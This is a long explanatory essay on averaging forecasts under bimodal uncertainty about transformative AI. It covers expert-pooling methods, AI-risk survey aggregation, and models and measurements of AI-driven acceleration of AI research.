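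E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]).

A graph of final output against the growth rate shows why. The graph curves upward, so it lies below a straight line joining its points at 2% and 15%. At 8.5%, the height of the line is the average of the two outputs, and the height of the curve is the output of an economy that grows at 8.5%. The average output is therefore higher than the output at the average growth rate. If the graph curved downward, it would be lower. If the graph were straight, the two would be equal, and it wouldn't matter whether the planner averaged the growth rates or the outputs.

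The gap widens with time. The steady growth rate that would produce the average output is 10.2% over ten years, 11.6% over twenty and 13.4% over fifty. It approaches 15% because the transformative world eventually accounts for almost all of the average output. If a ministry uses average growth to estimate its expected tax revenue in 2076, its estimate will be far too low, even if its probabilities are correct.

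For some purposes, though, averaging growth rates is nearly right. Suppose the government values every doubling of output equally, so that going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 2 to 4. It would value a guaranteed output of 2.22 as much as an even chance of 1.22 or 4.05. Steady growth at the average rate of 8.5% gives 2.26, which is very close. The average growth rate is therefore a good guide to what the output is worth to such a government, even though it is a poor guide to how much output there will be.

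Savage (2002) illustrates this kind of error in *The Flaw of Averages* with a statistician who drowns while wading across a river that is three feet deep on average. He also describes a company that stocks 5,000 units of a perishable antibiotic every month because average demand is 5,000. Suppose demand is 3,000 in half the months and 7,000 in the rest. The company sells 3,000 units in a slow month and its full stock of 5,000 in a busy one. Its sales average 4,000 rather than the planned 5,000, because it can't make up for slow months in busy ones.

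Simon's paint factory was right to plan on average sales because its costs were quadratic. Savage's later book, also called *The Flaw of Averages*, therefore goes too far in saying that "Plans based on average assumptions are wrong on average" (quoted in The Objective Standard's review of the book). Planning on the average fails in Savage's examples because the payoffs bend sharply. A wader is fine until the water is too deep, and a company cannot sell stock it does not have.

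### Half preparing for two worlds

Preparation for transformative AI may have this kind of payoff. Suppose a country that has not prepared loses 100 in the transformative world and nothing in the normal world. Full preparation costs 20 and prevents the whole loss. Half preparation costs 10. The government has to choose now, without waiting for a signal.

If *p* is the chance of the transformative world, doing nothing has an expected loss of 100*p* and full preparation always has a loss of 20. The expected loss from half preparation depends on how much of the damage it prevents. The table shows two possibilities.

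| Chance of the transformative world | No preparation | Half, preventing nothing | Half, preventing 60% | Full preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **10** | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 20% | 20 | 30 | **18** | 20 |
| 30% | 30 | 40 | 22 | **20** |
| 50% | 50 | 60 | 30 | **20** |

If half preparation prevents nothing, like a flood wall built to half the necessary height, it costs 10 more than doing nothing at every probability. The government should do nothing when the chance is below 20% and prepare fully when it is above.

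If half preparation prevents 60% of the loss, its expected cost is 10 + 40*p*. That is less than the 100*p* expected with no preparation when *p* is above 1/6, and less than the 20 for full preparation when *p* is below 1/4. Between those probabilities, half preparation is the best choice, even though neither possible outcome is moderate. Half a stockpile of medicine, for example, may prevent more than half the harm if doctors give it to the patients who need it most.

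More generally, if half preparation prevents a fraction *f* of the loss, it is the best choice when *p* lies between 0.1/*f* and 0.1/(1 − *f*). Such probabilities exist only if *f* is more than one half, meaning that the first half of the money prevents more than half of the loss. If *f* is exactly one half, all three options tie when *p* is 20%, and half preparation is never better than both of the others. If *f* is 80%, half preparation is best when *p* is between 12.5% and 50%.

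The table averages losses, which is right if the government minds a loss of 100 exactly five times as much as a loss of 20. Averaging growth rates before working out the losses would be a serious mistake. Suppose the loss occurs only if growth exceeds 10%. A planner who uses the mean growth rate will see no danger until the chance of the transformative world reaches about 62%, when the mean passes 10%. A planner who uses the median will see none until the chance reaches about 50%. Yet if the choice is between full preparation and none, the government should prepare as soon as the chance passes 20%.

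Governments may also give large losses more than proportional weight, as Mishkin suggested. If the harm grows with the square of the total cost, the government in the 60% case should begin half preparation at a probability of only 1.3% and move to full preparation at 12.5%. Half preparation is still useful, but at much lower probabilities. People who reject half measures on principle, or always favour them, are making an assumption about costs, usually without stating it.

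Farmers make similar decisions when they protect crops from frost, and their forecasts sometimes have two peaks. Bertossa, Hitchcock and colleagues (2021), in *Bimodality in ensemble forecasts of 2 m temperature*, examined forecasts made by running a weather model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. In some regions, more than 30% of the temperature forecasts were bimodal, most often two to three weeks ahead. Over some continental regions, the peaks were up to 15°C apart. The average of the 50 runs lay near the least likely temperature between the peaks.

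Replacing such a forecast with a bell curve can reverse a farmer's decision. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a cold spell centred on −2°C and a 70% chance of mild weather centred on 10°C, each with a standard deviation of 1.5°C. The chance of frost is about 27%, but a single bell curve with the same overall mean and standard deviation gives 13%. If protection costs a fifth of the loss it prevents, the farmer should protect the crop, but a farmer relying on the bell curve would leave it unprotected.

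### Smooth paths that no world follows

Planners often need a whole path, such as growth in each of the next ten years. The usual way to summarise many possible paths is to report their average or median at each date separately. This can remove the feature that a planner needs to see.

Epidemiologists faced the problem during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they simulated outbreaks many times under different plausible assumptions to produce an ensemble of curves. *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) showed that the standard way of summarising these curves, at fixed times, underestimates their extremes.

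Suppose an outbreak will bring 4,000 cases in its worst week and 1,000 in each of nine other weeks, and the worst week is equally likely to be any of the ten. The average is then 1,300 cases in every week, with no peak. The 75th percentile for each week is only 1,000 cases, so every possible outbreak peaks above it, not just the quarter that a reader might expect.

A hospital ordering masks for a whole epidemic can use the weekly averages, because they add up to the correct expected total number of patients. But the number of beds it needs depends on the peak, which the weekly averages can underestimate. The peak of the average curve can never be higher than the average of the peaks, which also follows from Jensen's inequality.

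The same thing happens with an AI take-off of uncertain date. Suppose growth is 2% a year until a take-off and 15% afterwards, and the take-off is equally likely to begin in any of the next ten years. Average growth rises by 1.3 points a year, from 3.3% in the first year to 15% in the tenth, but on every possible path growth jumps by 13 points in a single year. An unemployment system designed for the average path would face ten years' worth of change at once. The average path also looks like a forecast of gradual change, even if everyone who contributed to it expects a sudden one.

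Uncertainty about place has the same effect as uncertainty about time. *Basic ensemble Products*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, describes a case in which every model run predicts a violent storm, but each puts it in a different place. Averaging the runs produces a map of a shallow depression with weak winds. The guide advises forecasters to look at the individual runs or at the probability of crossing a chosen threshold. It describes the average as suitable for temperature and pressure, which usually follow roughly a bell curve. The two-peaked forecasts that Bertossa and colleagues found are exceptions.

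In 2019, when Britain was due to leave the European Union and nobody knew on what terms, the Bank of England's forecasts assumed a smooth transition to the average of a range of possible trading relationships. The governor, Mark Carney, acknowledged to reporters in the Bank's *Opening Remarks by the Governor* (2019) that an average of different outcomes "is not the same as a specific deal".

By August, the assumption of a smooth exit had made the forecasts inconsistent. They left out the possibility of leaving without a deal, but they used market prices for sterling and interest rates, and investors were giving that possibility more and more weight. The Bank of England's *Prospects for inflation* (2019) explains that the forecasts therefore combined a smooth exit with the cheap pound and low interest rates that came from fear of no deal, a combination that no actual outcome was likely to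 produce. Forecast inflation reached 2.4% by the end of the period, against a target of 2%, and the Bank's illustrations suggested that it would be lower with market prices more consistent with a deal.

The Bank had a reasonable defence. It routinely bases its forecasts on government policy, and it published the inconsistency along with estimates of its size. It could also change interest rates once the terms became clear, and it said the response could go in either direction. The averaged path would have been more dangerous for a company deciding whether to build a factory.

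### Fat tails

In the two-world example the planner at least knows where the second peak is. With a fat tail, most of the average may come from events that nobody has yet seen. The standard example is a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x ≥ m,

where *m* is the smallest possible loss and the exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare. The mean is αm/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. The median is m × 2^(1/α).

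An exponent of about 1.16 gives the "80/20" pattern, in which the largest 20% of losses make up 80% of the total. The largest 1% alone make up just over half. If the smallest loss is $1 million, the median is $1.8 million and the mean is $7.2 million. About 90% of losses are below the mean. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives 92% for a power law of this kind.

Small changes in the exponent have a large effect on the mean and hardly any on the typical loss:

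| Exponent α | Median loss | Mean loss | Share of losses below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.4 million | $2 million | 75% |
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $3 million | 81% |
| 1.16 | $1.8 million | $7.2 million | 90% |
| 1.05 | $1.9 million | $21 million | 96% |

Suppose a safety measure would cost $5 million per accident prevented. A planner who cares only about expected cost would buy it if the exponent is 1.16 but not if it is 1.5. Someone who judged it by a typical accident would reject it in both cases.

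Collecting more data helps little. With an exponent of 1.16, the average of 100 losses has an even chance of being below about $4.4 million, when the true mean is $7.2 million. With 10,000 losses, the even-odds figure is still only about $5.7 million. The rare disasters that would pull the average up are usually missing from the sample. Halving the typical error of the sample average takes roughly 150 times as much data, compared with four times as much when losses follow a bell curve. Taleb complains that the law of large numbers, which guarantees that sample averages eventually approach the true mean, works too slowly here to be useful in practice.

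Real losses can't exceed everything there is to lose, so the mean is finite whatever the exponent, but it depends on where that limit lies. Capping each loss at $1 billion reduces the mean for an exponent of 1.05 from $21 million to $6.8 million, while a cap of $1 trillion reduces it only to $11 million. For AI accidents, estimates of the average would therefore depend heavily on what people think the worst possible case is, and past accidents provide little evidence about that.

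A rare extreme can also make the mean a poor guide to a decision. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* give an example where a quantity is almost always −1 but very large on rare occasions, so that its mean is exactly zero. If the extreme has a 1% chance, its value is 99. The planner must choose either −1 or +1, and the penalty is the distance between the choice and the outcome. Both choices are equally far from the mean, so a planner who considers only the mean might pick +1, which has an expected penalty of 2.96, compared with 1 for −1. Because the penalty grows only in proportion to the error, the planner does best to choose for the typical case and accept a huge miss one time in a hundred. A government that has to pay for the damage cannot treat the rare case so lightly, because a disaster that costs 99 and happens 1% of the time adds 0.99 to the expected bill every time the risk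 is run.

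## What happens when forecasts from people who disagree are averaged?

So far we have assumed that the finance ministry knows its own probabilities. In practice it would have to get them from advisers, whose probabilities on AI may differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

Suppose one adviser puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20% and another puts it close to zero. The average, about 10%, is still the chance of a full catastrophe rather than a forecast of a partial one, just as the pooled chance of the transformative world still refers to two distinct outcomes. Any gap in the middle is between the advisers' opinions, since perhaps nobody thinks the chance is 10%.

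Pooling forecasts can produce the same two-peaked curve whether the experts agree or disagree. If every member of a panel gives the transformative world a 50% chance, the members agree completely, and each forecast has two peaks. If half the members are sure of 2% growth and the other half are sure of 15%, the panel is deeply split, but each forecast has a single peak. The ministry should treat these panels differently. Questioning more members of the united panel would teach it little, so it would have to wait for events. With the split panel, it could look into which half has the better reasons.

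### Averaging two growth forecasts

Suppose one expert's forecast of annual growth is a bell curve centred on 2% and another's is a bell curve centred on 15%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. There are two common ways to average them.

The linear opinion pool averages probabilities. For any growth rate *x*, it takes the heights of the two experts' curves and averages them:

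f(x) = ½f₁(x) + ½f₂(x).

At 2%, the first expert's curve is at its peak and the second's is practically zero, so the pooled curve is half as high as the first expert's. The same happens in reverse at 15%. At 8.5%, both curves and their average are practically zero, so the pooled curve has two separate peaks.

The other method averages quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, so the median is the 50% quantile. For any share *p*, the method takes the growth rate at that point on each expert's curve and averages the two rates:

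Q(p) = ½Q₁(p) + ½Q₂(p).

Every quantile of the second expert's forecast is 13 points above the first expert's. The result is therefore a bell curve of the same width, centred halfway between them:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average of probabilities | Average of quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.7% | 13.7% | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| Median | 2% | 15% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 90th percentile | 3.3% | 16.3% | 15.8% | 9.8% |
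| Chance of growth between 7.5% and 9.5% | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 50 million | 68% |

Averaging quantiles has produced a confident forecast of something that both experts consider practically impossible.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that the two methods always give the same mean but that averaging quantiles gives a lower variance. In this example, the quantile average has a standard deviation of one point, compared with 6.6 for the linear pool. The linear pool's variance includes a term for the distance between the experts' means, which the quantile average's variance lacks when the forecasts are bell curves. If the second expert raised the forecast from 15% to 30%, the quantile average would move to 16%, but its standard deviation would still be one point.

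A third method, logarithmic pooling, multiplies the heights of the two curves, takes the square root and rescales the result so the probabilities add up to one. With two bell curves of equal width, it gives the same single peak at 8.5%. One forecaster who recommends the method tried it on two forecasts centred on 10 and 20 and was surprised to get one peak instead of two.

Taylor and Meng call the linear pool the most common way to combine experts' probabilities, but they point out that it tends to widen the spread and that the narrower forecast from averaging quantiles may be better calibrated. Lichtendahl and colleagues compared the methods on professional forecasts of GDP growth and inflation, where experts rarely disagree by anywhere near 13 points. If the two centres were 2% and 3%, the standard deviation would be 1.1 points with the linear pool and 1 point with the quantile average,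 so the choice of method would hardly matter.

However, quantile averaging has a discouraging record. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) applied it to data from 49 studies of expert judgement. Quantile averaging gave the most informative forecasts of the methods compared, but a statistical test rejected their accuracy at the 5% level in 28 of the studies and at the 0.1% level in 15. If the forecasts had been accurate, we would expect two or three rejections at the 5% level and probably none at the 0.1% level.

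Averaging quantiles makes most sense when the experts are estimating the same quantity and have erred on opposite sides of it, as two forecasters of sea level might. But two independent estimates that are each accurate to about one point should hardly ever differ by more than four points, and these differ by 13, so at least one of the experts must be far too confident. Anyone who still thinks the true value lies near the middle should make the curve around 8.5% much wider.

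People can average quantiles without meaning to. Surveys often ask each expert only for a low, a middle and a high estimate, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Averaging the experts' answers at each percentile is quick and requires no assumptions about the rest of their distributions, but the averages don't show whether the experts formed two camps.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

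*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought two such camps together in the spring of 2023. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 "concerned" participants were all specialists, whom the institute found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement.

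The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

By the end, the median forecast had fallen from 25% to 20% among the concerned and risen from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Persuasion had little to do with some of this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

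Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each camp could summarise the other's arguments well. Both camps also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The two camps differed more about speed and about which kinds of argument to trust. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they doubted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Averaging those medians, which is a form of quantile averaging, gives about 2248, roughly two centuries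 from either.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median sceptic a 30% chance, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. Much of the disagreement about 2100 is therefore about timing, which a pooled probability for 2100 alone does not show.

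Rosenberg and colleagues recruited these people because they disagreed, so the gap is not evidence that AI experts in general form two camps. But there were two camps in this group, and eight weeks of discussion barely moved them. Such small shifts may be normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Scholars rarely abandoned their original theory.

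### Is the pooled risk 10% or 1.7%?

The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is 10.06%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, which is logarithmic pooling applied to a yes-or-no question. The odds of an event with probability *p* are p/(1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25 and 0.12% becomes about 0.0012. Their geometric mean is the square root of their product, about 0.0173. Dividing this by 1.0173 converts it back to a probability of 1.7%.

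The two answers differ by a factor of six because they respond to different people:

| Concerned forecast | Sceptical forecast | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 0.012% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| 40% | 0.12% | 20.1% | 2.8% |

If the sceptics cut their forecast to a tenth, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, while the geometric mean falls by more than two-thirds. If the concerned camp doubles its forecast, the arithmetic mean doubles and the geometric mean rises by only about one percentage point.

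The case for the arithmetic mean is strongest when one adviser is right and nobody knows which. The overall chance of catastrophe is then

P(catastrophe) = w × 20% + (1 − w) × 0.12%,

where *w* is the chance that the concerned adviser is right. With *w* at one half, this is the arithmetic mean. To get 1.7% from the same formula, one would have to set *w* at about 8%. Someone who splits their trust equally and then reports 1.7% is in effect betting more than eleven to one on the sceptic.

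*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay defending the arithmetic mean, adds that the geometric mean of odds can give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose that exactly one of three events, A, B and C, must happen. Three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The arithmetic mean gives each event one-third, as it should. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.4%. Rescaling the three figures to add up to 100% makes the pooled probability of A depend on whether anyone also asked about B and C.

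Even so, the geometric mean has done better in practice. Researchers who pooled the forecasts of 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions found that it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. An analysis of about 850 resolved questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, found the same, but the difference was small. The geometric mean had an average squared error of 0.130, compared with 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. In that analysis, giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the type of average.

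One explanation is that extreme forecasts often come from people who know more. A reader of the essay simulated experts who checked on a developing situation at random times. Those who had looked most recently tended to give probabilities nearer 0% or 100%, and the geometric mean of odds did better because it gave their forecasts more weight. Another explanation is that the forecasters in these datasets were underconfident. In that case, any method that pushed the average towards 0% or 100% would have improved it.

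Sometimes no average is right. Suppose two experts begin at 50%, collect independent evidence, and each arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence that shifts the odds three to one against the event, so together their evidence shifts the odds nine to one against, and the combined probability is 10%. If they had both begun at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined probability would be 50%. Anyone pooling the two forecasts therefore needs to know where the experts started and how much of their evidence they share.

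In the AI collaboration, the camps had shared their evidence and still disagreed, mainly because they viewed the world differently. Their forecasts look more like the results of two rival theories, at least one of them badly wrong, than like two noisy estimates of the same quantity. For a decision about AI risk, the arithmetic mean therefore seems the better starting point. But equal weights are only a convention, and someone who trusted the sceptics nine times as much would get an average of 2.1%. Whether either camp deserves more weight depends on how accurate its members' past forecasts have been.

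One of the sceptics saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that AI would kill most of humanity, because both were "too damn high".

### How one survey gave 1.6%, 10% and 17%

The choice of average mattered a great deal in a contest the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, announced in 2022. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if advanced AI were built, and offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind. A health economist's entry estimated the risk from an out-of-control AI at 1.6%.

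The economist used a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires six steps. For example, aligning AI systems must prove hard, and people must fail to contain a system that seeks power. In a survey, 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The economist then created 5,000 synthetic forecasts by drawing each step's probability from a randomly chosen respondent and multiplying the six together. Toby Ord and two colleagues had used the same technique to study why we see no alien civilisations.

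About half of the synthetic forecasts put the risk below 3%, and about one in twenty put it at 50% or more. The results skew low because one low answer makes the whole product low. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a final step that is certain leaves the product unchanged. The economist treated the forecasts as possible worlds and concluded that we probably live in one with a low risk. The geometric mean of odds across these worlds was 1.6%, and the arithmetic mean was 9.65%.

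A smaller example helps explain the gap. Suppose catastrophe requires two independent steps, and for each step half the experts say 10% and half say 90%. Mixing their answers gives four equally likely products, 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, so most of these worlds are fairly safe. Yet the mean of the four is 25%, the same as multiplying the average answers, 50% and 50%. Uncertainty about independent steps spreads out the possible worlds without changing the overall chance of catastrophe. The geometric mean of odds gives 12.5% only because it is a different kind of average.

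Several readers objected to the 1.6%. One pointed out that the essay's own figures gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk exceeded 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, so the overall chance cannot be 1.6%.

Another reader described a bet on two coins. A player wins $80 if both land heads and otherwise loses $20. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The player's chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, or 25% overall, which makes the bet worth $5 on average. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives about 9%, and a player who relied on that figure would turn the bet down. The objection seems decisive for betting odds, which was how the fund had framed its question. The economist replied that the choice of average mattered less than the distribution, which no single number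 could replace.

A separate objection concerned mixing answers from different respondents. Suppose one person gives each of the six steps a 10% chance and another gives each 99%. Their overall forecasts are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Creating synthetic forecasters by picking one of the two people's answers at random for each step lowers the average to 2.6%, because most of these forecasters are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others, unlike either real person.

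When the economist kept each survey respondent's six answers together, the geometric mean of odds rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%, but the arithmetic mean rose from just under 10% to 17.3%, slightly above the fund's own figure. Separately, dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised the geometric mean to about 7%. So the headline estimate depended heavily on a few very low answers as well as on the type of average.

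The essay's practical advice is sounder than its estimate. It recommended spending more to find out whether the risk is high or low, and preparing a strategy for each case. Suppose a disaster would cost 100, full preparation would cost 5 and prevent the loss, and the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%. Doing nothing has an expected loss of about 10, so the government should prepare. A government that used the geometric mean would expect a loss of only 1.7 and would wrongly do nothing. If the government could first learn which probability was right, it would pay 5 in one case and accept an expected loss of 0.12 in the other, for an average of about 2.6. The information would be worth about 2.4, nearly half the cost of preparing. If both advisers had said 10%, the government would have no disagreement to settle and would simply prepare.

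This works only if someone can find out which probability is right in time to act. A forecaster can split the same 10% risk into an even chance of 1% or 19%, or into a 10% chance of near-certain disaster and a 90% chance of near-certain safety. The split helps a planner only if its parts correspond to something that research could discover or policy could change.

### What a published median hides

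Reports of expert opinion often give only the median forecast. Suppose every participant in the AI collaboration had given their camp's final median. The median of all 22 forecasts would then be 10.06%, halfway between the two camps. It would have been 0.12% if one concerned participant had dropped out, or 20% if one sceptic had. When opinion is divided this evenly, the median depends mostly on who agreed to take part.

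When a clear majority of experts agree, the median is stable but can conceal a large minority. The median is 5% if every expert says 5%, but also if 51% of them say 5% and 49% say 50%, in which case the arithmetic mean is 27%. A government that gave every expert equal weight would have much more reason to prepare in the second case, but it couldn't distinguish the two cases using only the median.

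Publishing every forecast solves this problem, and Rosenberg and colleagues list their participants' individual forecasts in an appendix. These forecasts still don't show whether each forecaster expects one kind of future or two. Some respondents to the economist's survey explained that their own views had two peaks, but the form allowed only one number per question.

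## Are the pace of AI progress and its economic effects likely to be bimodal?

Disagreement among forecasters is weak evidence that outcomes will fall into two clusters. Better evidence would be a process that makes moderate AI progress less likely than either slower or faster progress. The best-developed candidate is a feedback loop in which AI does the research that improves AI.

### AI that improves AI

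*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers. Better AI would do faster research, which would produce still better AI, and progress could become extremely fast even without more computer chips. But research gets harder once people have made the easy discoveries, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

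A single number, *r*, captures the contest. It is the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research effort so far doubles. A doubling in quality means that the same chips can do twice as much AI work. The next doubling of the software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the last doubling has also made research twice as fast. The time needed for each doubling, relative to the one before, is therefore

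2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r).

If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. If it is higher, the doublings come faster and faster, and if it is lower, they slow down. Small differences in *r* add up quickly. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months:

| *r* | Length of the eleventh doubling, relative to the first | Total improvement after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.7 | 40-fold |
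| 0.9 | 2.2 | 86-fold |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 256-fold |
| 1.1 | 0.53 | 1,600-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 240,000-fold |

Eth and Davidson conclude from evidence on past research that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Suppose a forecaster's belief about *r* is a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The belief has a single peak, but outcomes within one standard deviation of that peak range from a 40-fold improvement to a 240,000-fold one. People with similar views about how research works can therefore expect very different futures.

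This forecaster's possible outcomes differ greatly, but measured in doublings their distribution has only one peak, at about six, and a long tail of faster outcomes. A second peak appears only if something limits the fast cases. Some limit must exist, because the formula gives infinite progress within the two years for any *r* above about 1.24. If the software can improve at most 10,000-fold before it reaches a physical limit, the forecaster should expect a 22% chance of reaching that limit within two years, and those cases form the second peak. There is a 50% chance of an improvement below 256-fold and a 28% chance of one in between. The distribution then has two peaks with substantial probability between them, and uncertainty about where the limit lies would blur the upper peak.

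Davidson's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, gives rough probabilities for the size of such an explosion. It estimates a chance of about 60% that the explosion would compress more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. That leaves about 40% for three years or less and about 40% for between three and ten years, so even a leading proponent of the feedback argument puts substantial probability on an intermediate outcome.

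### What could weaken the loop

The simple model assumes that doubling the software doubles the speed of research. It may not, because researchers also need chips to run experiments, and better software doesn't add any. Suppose that each doubling of the software multiplies the speed of research by only 2^a, with *a* between 0 and 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. If *a* is one half, progress speeds up only when *r* is above 2. With an *r* of 1.2, which looked explosive in the simple model, the eleventh doubling would take ten times as long as the first.

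Eth and Davidson discuss this bottleneck and a second one, the months it takes to train a new AI system from scratch. If every doubling needed a fresh three-month training run, no value of *r* could produce more than eight doublings in two years, and the 240,000-fold improvement would shrink to 256-fold. The limit would be higher if developers could combine several doublings' worth of ideas in one run. Eth and Davidson find possible workarounds for both bottlenecks and conclude that a runaway loop could still happen.

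Some research tasks may also resist automation. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast and people still do the other 20% at the old speed, research as a whole becomes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, research would be only five times as fast. Such bottlenecks narrow the gap between the fast and slow futures, because large differences in AI ability make only modest differences to the pace of progress.

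The tasks most likely to resist automation are those where nobody can check the answer quickly. METR recently added some of these to its tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a promising research direction is a similar task, and automated training is hard to apply to it because success takes so long to confirm.

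The models are improving at such judgements, however. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested whether its models could pick a better next step than a human researcher had. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step in a session is much easier than deciding what to study for a year, but AI has at least some skill at such judgements.

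### Has AI research sped up?

If the loop has started, its effects should appear first inside the AI companies. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

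The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores have climbed about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests the figure may be lower with other companies included because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

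METR's staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they are confident faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

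A doubled pace is well above a plateau and far below an explosion, and it is weak evidence about which of the two will follow. In the simple model, if the first doubling takes four months, the third is complete after about 11 months when *r* is 1.2 and after about 14 months when *r* is 0.8. Those two paths would be hard to tell apart with estimates as rough as METR's. The model also describes fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips, and no company has fully automated its research yet.

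Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines three stages of the loop. Better AI has added more research labour than Davidson had expected. That added labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of chips, which is evidence against some economists' view that computing power already limits progress tightly. A given amount of research effort has also produced slightly more progress than expected. Davidson therefore thinks an explosion is somewhat more likely than before, but that it "still could go either way", since a shortage of chips could start to matter later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case software would improve much more slowly if developers stopped adding chips.

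One comparison suggests the bottleneck may already be having some effect. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that using AI had roughly quadrupled their output. If that is right and the company's progress has only doubled, research speed has risen roughly with the square root of labour, so *a* is about one half. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and if their output has actually only doubled, the evidence fits without any bottleneck.

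Davidson also describes a future that fits neither extreme. If AI takes over all AI research but the feedback loop is too weak to keep accelerating progress, the pace doubles or triples and stays there. Davidson thinks even that pace would be more than society could handle.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's staff drew about 15,000 tasks from the company's work records, and Claude investigated how much of each task AI had done. A separate copy of Claude then rated the tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% were rated as collaboration or above, but none as fully autonomous.

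A jump from 1% to 26% in six months in the share of work that AI leads could come from steady progress as well as from a take-off. Suppose the degree of automation across tasks follows a bell curve, and the curve moves towards greater automation at a constant speed. If 1% of tasks have passed the threshold for "AI leads" in February and 26% have in August, then 85% will have passed it by the following February. The share rises fastest when the middle of the curve crosses the threshold, even though nothing has accelerated. Measures of speed, such as METR's, are therefore better evidence about feedback than the share of work that AI leads.

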